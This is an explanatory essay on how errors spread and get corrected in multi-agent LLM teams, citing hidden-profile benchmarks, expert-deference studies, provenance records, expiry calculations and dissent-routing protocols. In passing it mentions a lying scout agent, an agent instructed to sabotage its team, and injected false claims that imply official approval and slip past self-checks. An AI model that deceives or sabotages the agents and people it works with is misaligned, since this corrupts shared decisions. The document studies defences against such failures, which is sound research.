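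The error was unusually easy to correct because the AP could disown the message and the White House had direct knowledge of the facts. The recovery still didn't undo every loss. In the statement *Meltdown Moments*, Chilton (2013), a US derivatives regulator, says high-frequency traders probably made money both as prices fell and as they recovered, while others sold and could not buy back in.

### When only one agent knows better

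Correction is harder when the agent with the right information is an ordinary member of the group. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with hidden-profile tasks, a method from social psychology. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The evidence available to all four favoured the wrong option, and only one agent held the facts needed to identify the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic counted how often a majority chose the right option in 400 episodes per model.

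Groups running Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts succeeded almost every time, so the groups had trouble sharing and accepting the facts rather than reasoning from them. If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would choose the right option 31% of the time, so some groups did worse than chance, presumably because the shared evidence misled them.

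These scores don't show whether the agent with the decisive facts kept quiet or spoke up and failed to persuade the others. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found evidence of agents keeping quiet. On the 65 hidden-profile tasks in their benchmark, HiddenBench, groups across 15 models were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information.

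In one task, a group must choose where to evacuate people. All the agents know that West City has hotels ready and can be reached by a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself. The agents could generally use such facts once someone mentioned them, but they rarely tried to find out what the others knew. On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23% of the time after discussion, compared with 38.5% for human groups.

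### Why more scepticism is not enough

A more sceptical agent would have been better protected against the lying scout in Anthropic's earlier experiment, but in a hidden-profile task the same scepticism would make it harder for the one agent with the decisive facts to persuade the others.

Suppose a lone agent contradicts its group ten times. If eight of its claims are true, the group makes eight mistakes by rejecting them all and two by accepting them all. If only two are true, the numbers are reversed. A check that correctly classifies any claim 90% of the time would average one mistake in either case. The group therefore needs a better way to tell true claims from false ones, and changing its general level of trust doesn't provide one. Anthropic makes a similar point about courts, which discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

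Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. One agent received the reasoning of real experts. Telling the others which agent was the expert made no clear difference. Even when they were also urged to defer to it, the team's error was 82% larger than that agent's own error on the Moon task and 59% larger on the sea task.

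The transcripts suggest that the teams were averaging their members' views. On the Moon task and a task about choosing a student president, teams did better when non-experts yielded to the expert and worse when they proposed compromises. If four agents average equally, each can move the team's answer only a quarter of the way towards its own, which limits a saboteur as much as an expert. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, performance barely fell. However, these teams had no expert, so the experiment doesn't show that learning to follow an expert would make a team easier to sabotage.

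These tasks also used small, older models. Pappu and colleagues tested stronger ones on five sets of difficult questions. Teams that did not know which member was best had losses of 6.3% to 41.1% compared with a team that always used a right answer if any member had one. When the prompt named the best agent for each question, the losses were about 4% to 24%, and the team beat its best single member on four of the five sets. A real team would rarely have such precise information, but these results suggest that stronger models can use it.

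### Independent answers and unrelated sources

One remedy is for each agent to form its own answer before seeing the others'. This preserves evidence that a cascade would hide. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, it also helped Gemini 3 Flash resist peers that were all wrong.

But voting among independent answers fails when only a minority knows the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the five question sets, Pappu and colleagues' agents scored 14% by voting without discussion and 28% by discussing the questions, even though nobody had named an expert. Discussion was better on all five sets, by 2 to 14 points. The researchers also collected individual opinions before every discussion, but the survival teams still diluted their experts' opinions by averaging them with everyone else's. Independent answers therefore seem more useful as a first stage than as a complete remedy.

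Another option is to consult several unrelated sources, as the cautious traders did in 2013. If each source is right 90% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%, so a few sources give much of the protection of eleven separate tests. But if all of them make the same mistake on 5% of questions, adding more cannot reduce the error below 5%.

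Copies of one model make poor independent sources. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

### Records of where claims came from

An agent can tell how many independent sources support a claim only if it knows where each source got the claim. A record of origins would show, for example, that four web pages all repeat one forum post. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that keeps such a record and uses it to control which claims agents receive.

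The system splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns contradictory claims to their author with the conflicting evidence. All other claims are uncertain, and the system has three settings for them: forward them with a warning, verify only those from influential agents, or verify them all. The researchers inserted false claims into teams' work and compared these settings with a simpler method in which agents reviewed their own messages.

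| Method | Runs in which the error stayed out of the final result | Tokens per usable, error-free result | Seconds per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Record, with warnings on uncertain claims | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Record, verifying influential agents' uncertain claims | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Record, verifying all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

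The version of the record that used the fewest tokens provided most of the benefit. Verifying every uncertain claim prevented errors in only 5% more of the runs and used 2.7 times as many tokens.

Self-checking worked fairly well against plainly stated false claims, but it stopped no more than 6% of those that implied official approval. A record also does little unless the system acts on it. When Xie and colleagues stopped their system from blocking contradictory claims, only 3% of results were free of the error, about the same as with no protection.

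Checking influential agents first makes sense. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinated the others, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Early correction also leaves less work to redo. In one test, the team had produced about one round of contaminated work when the correction came at step 2, and nearly four when it came at step 6. Contaminated work would build up during any delay, so this increase doesn't show that the agents became more resistant to correction.

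The record of confirmed claims can also become an authority. The system checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. If a false claim entered the confirmed record, the system would block true claims that contradicted it, so agents would need a way to challenge the record as well.

### Expiry dates

Some false claims were true when they were made. Xie and colleagues used one such claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, to measure how errors spread. Their record stored the time of each claim, but they did not test whether old claims should expire.

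A simple calculation shows how expiry could work. Let *h* be the chance that an entry in the package list becomes outdated on a given day, *L* the loss for each day that agents use an outdated entry, and *c* the expense of checking it. If agents recheck the entry every *T* days, and *hT* is small, the expected loss per day is about *c*/*T* + *hLT*/2. The best interval is therefore

$$T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}$$

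Suppose an entry has a 1% chance of becoming outdated each day, and the effort of one check equals the harm an outdated entry does to one installer in two days. With one installer, the best interval between checks is 20 days. With fifty installers, an outdated entry does fifty times as much harm each day, and the best interval is just under three days. A source with more followers therefore needs more frequent checks, although one check can serve all of them.

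A claim's expiry date must depend on when somebody last checked the claim, because repetition doesn't make it more reliable. The AI Village agents discussed their imaginary mailing list for days, so under a rule based on the last mention, each discussion would have postponed the expiry date.

### A route for dissent

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested a system that decides which agent speaks next in a hidden-profile discussion. At every turn, all agents report how likely they think each answer is. The system can ask the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer or explain its own view, or it can ask the agent that has spoken least for new facts.

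On HiddenBench, the best version of this system averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. Babu and colleagues appear to have tested their system on only 45 of the 65 tasks, since its scores are consistently multiples of 1/45, but the fixed order on all 65. Even if every success with the fixed order had been on those 45 tasks, it would have scored only about 39% on them, so the choice of tasks cannot explain most of the difference. But it could explain why the system seemed to outperform agents that had all the facts from the start, which averaged 70%. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, the gain over a fixed order was smaller, from 50% to 67%.

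Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the option to call on quiet agents. Asking for new evidence also made a substantial difference, but asking an agent to challenge the leading answer had only a modest effect. This ranking may be specific to hidden-profile tasks, which are built around missing facts. If everyone already has the facts but trusts a source that misinterprets them, a direct challenge might help more.

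The procedure requires much more computation than having agents take turns in a fixed order. Before each turn, the system generates a message for each of the four kinds of request and asks every agent for new probabilities after each message. With four agents, that means four messages and sixteen sets of probabilities per turn, while a fixed order needs one message. Some of the improvement may come from trying several messages and keeping a good one.

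A less demanding procedure may also work. Li and colleagues found that a simple structured protocol substantially improved results on HiddenBench, while the prompting strategies they tried did not remove the problem. Appointing one sceptical agent seems less promising. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that a majority could prevail over repeated rounds even when the moderator initially opposed it.

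### Keeping a source or dropping it

Pappu and colleagues describe the preemption thesis, a philosophical case for authority that they trace to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. It holds that when a layperson recognises a genuine expert, the expert's judgment should replace the layperson's own instead of being weighed as one more piece of evidence. Deferring this way would have helped the survival teams, but the log-odds rule supports it only up to a point, because several less reliable agents can outweigh an expert if they reach the same answer independently.

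A stable source has other advantages. Agents that use the same package list install compatible versions, and its long record lets them estimate its reliability. One error is a poor reason to abandon it. After 180 successes and 20 failures, one more failure lowers the beta estimate of reliability only from 0.896 to 0.892. Similarly, the AP's followers had good reason to reject one tweet and keep reading the AP.

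But a long record can protect a source that has become worse, perhaps because its model has changed. Five more failures in a row would lower the estimate only to 0.87. If followers multiply their counts of past successes and failures by 0.9 after each result, as Sarker and colleagues did after each round, a source with a steady 90% record would drop from 0.83 to 0.53 after five failures. A follower whose own evidence is right 70% of the time should then overrule the source. A source that was still 90% reliable would fail five given questions in a row only once in 100,000 times.

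Agents can also displace a source for bad reasons. A committed minority can overturn a group's convention through persistence alone, without evidence that its alternative is better.

Followers that never check a source produce no evidence about whether it is still reliable, but not all of them need to check it. If each of fifty installers independently tests a new entry with a probability of 4%, the group runs two tests on average and has an 87% chance of running at least one. A conclusive test could then expose a bad entry before most agents install it, if the others wait for the results and believe a warning from a single agent. An agent that finds a fault should therefore publish its test along with the warning, so that others can repeat the test themselves.
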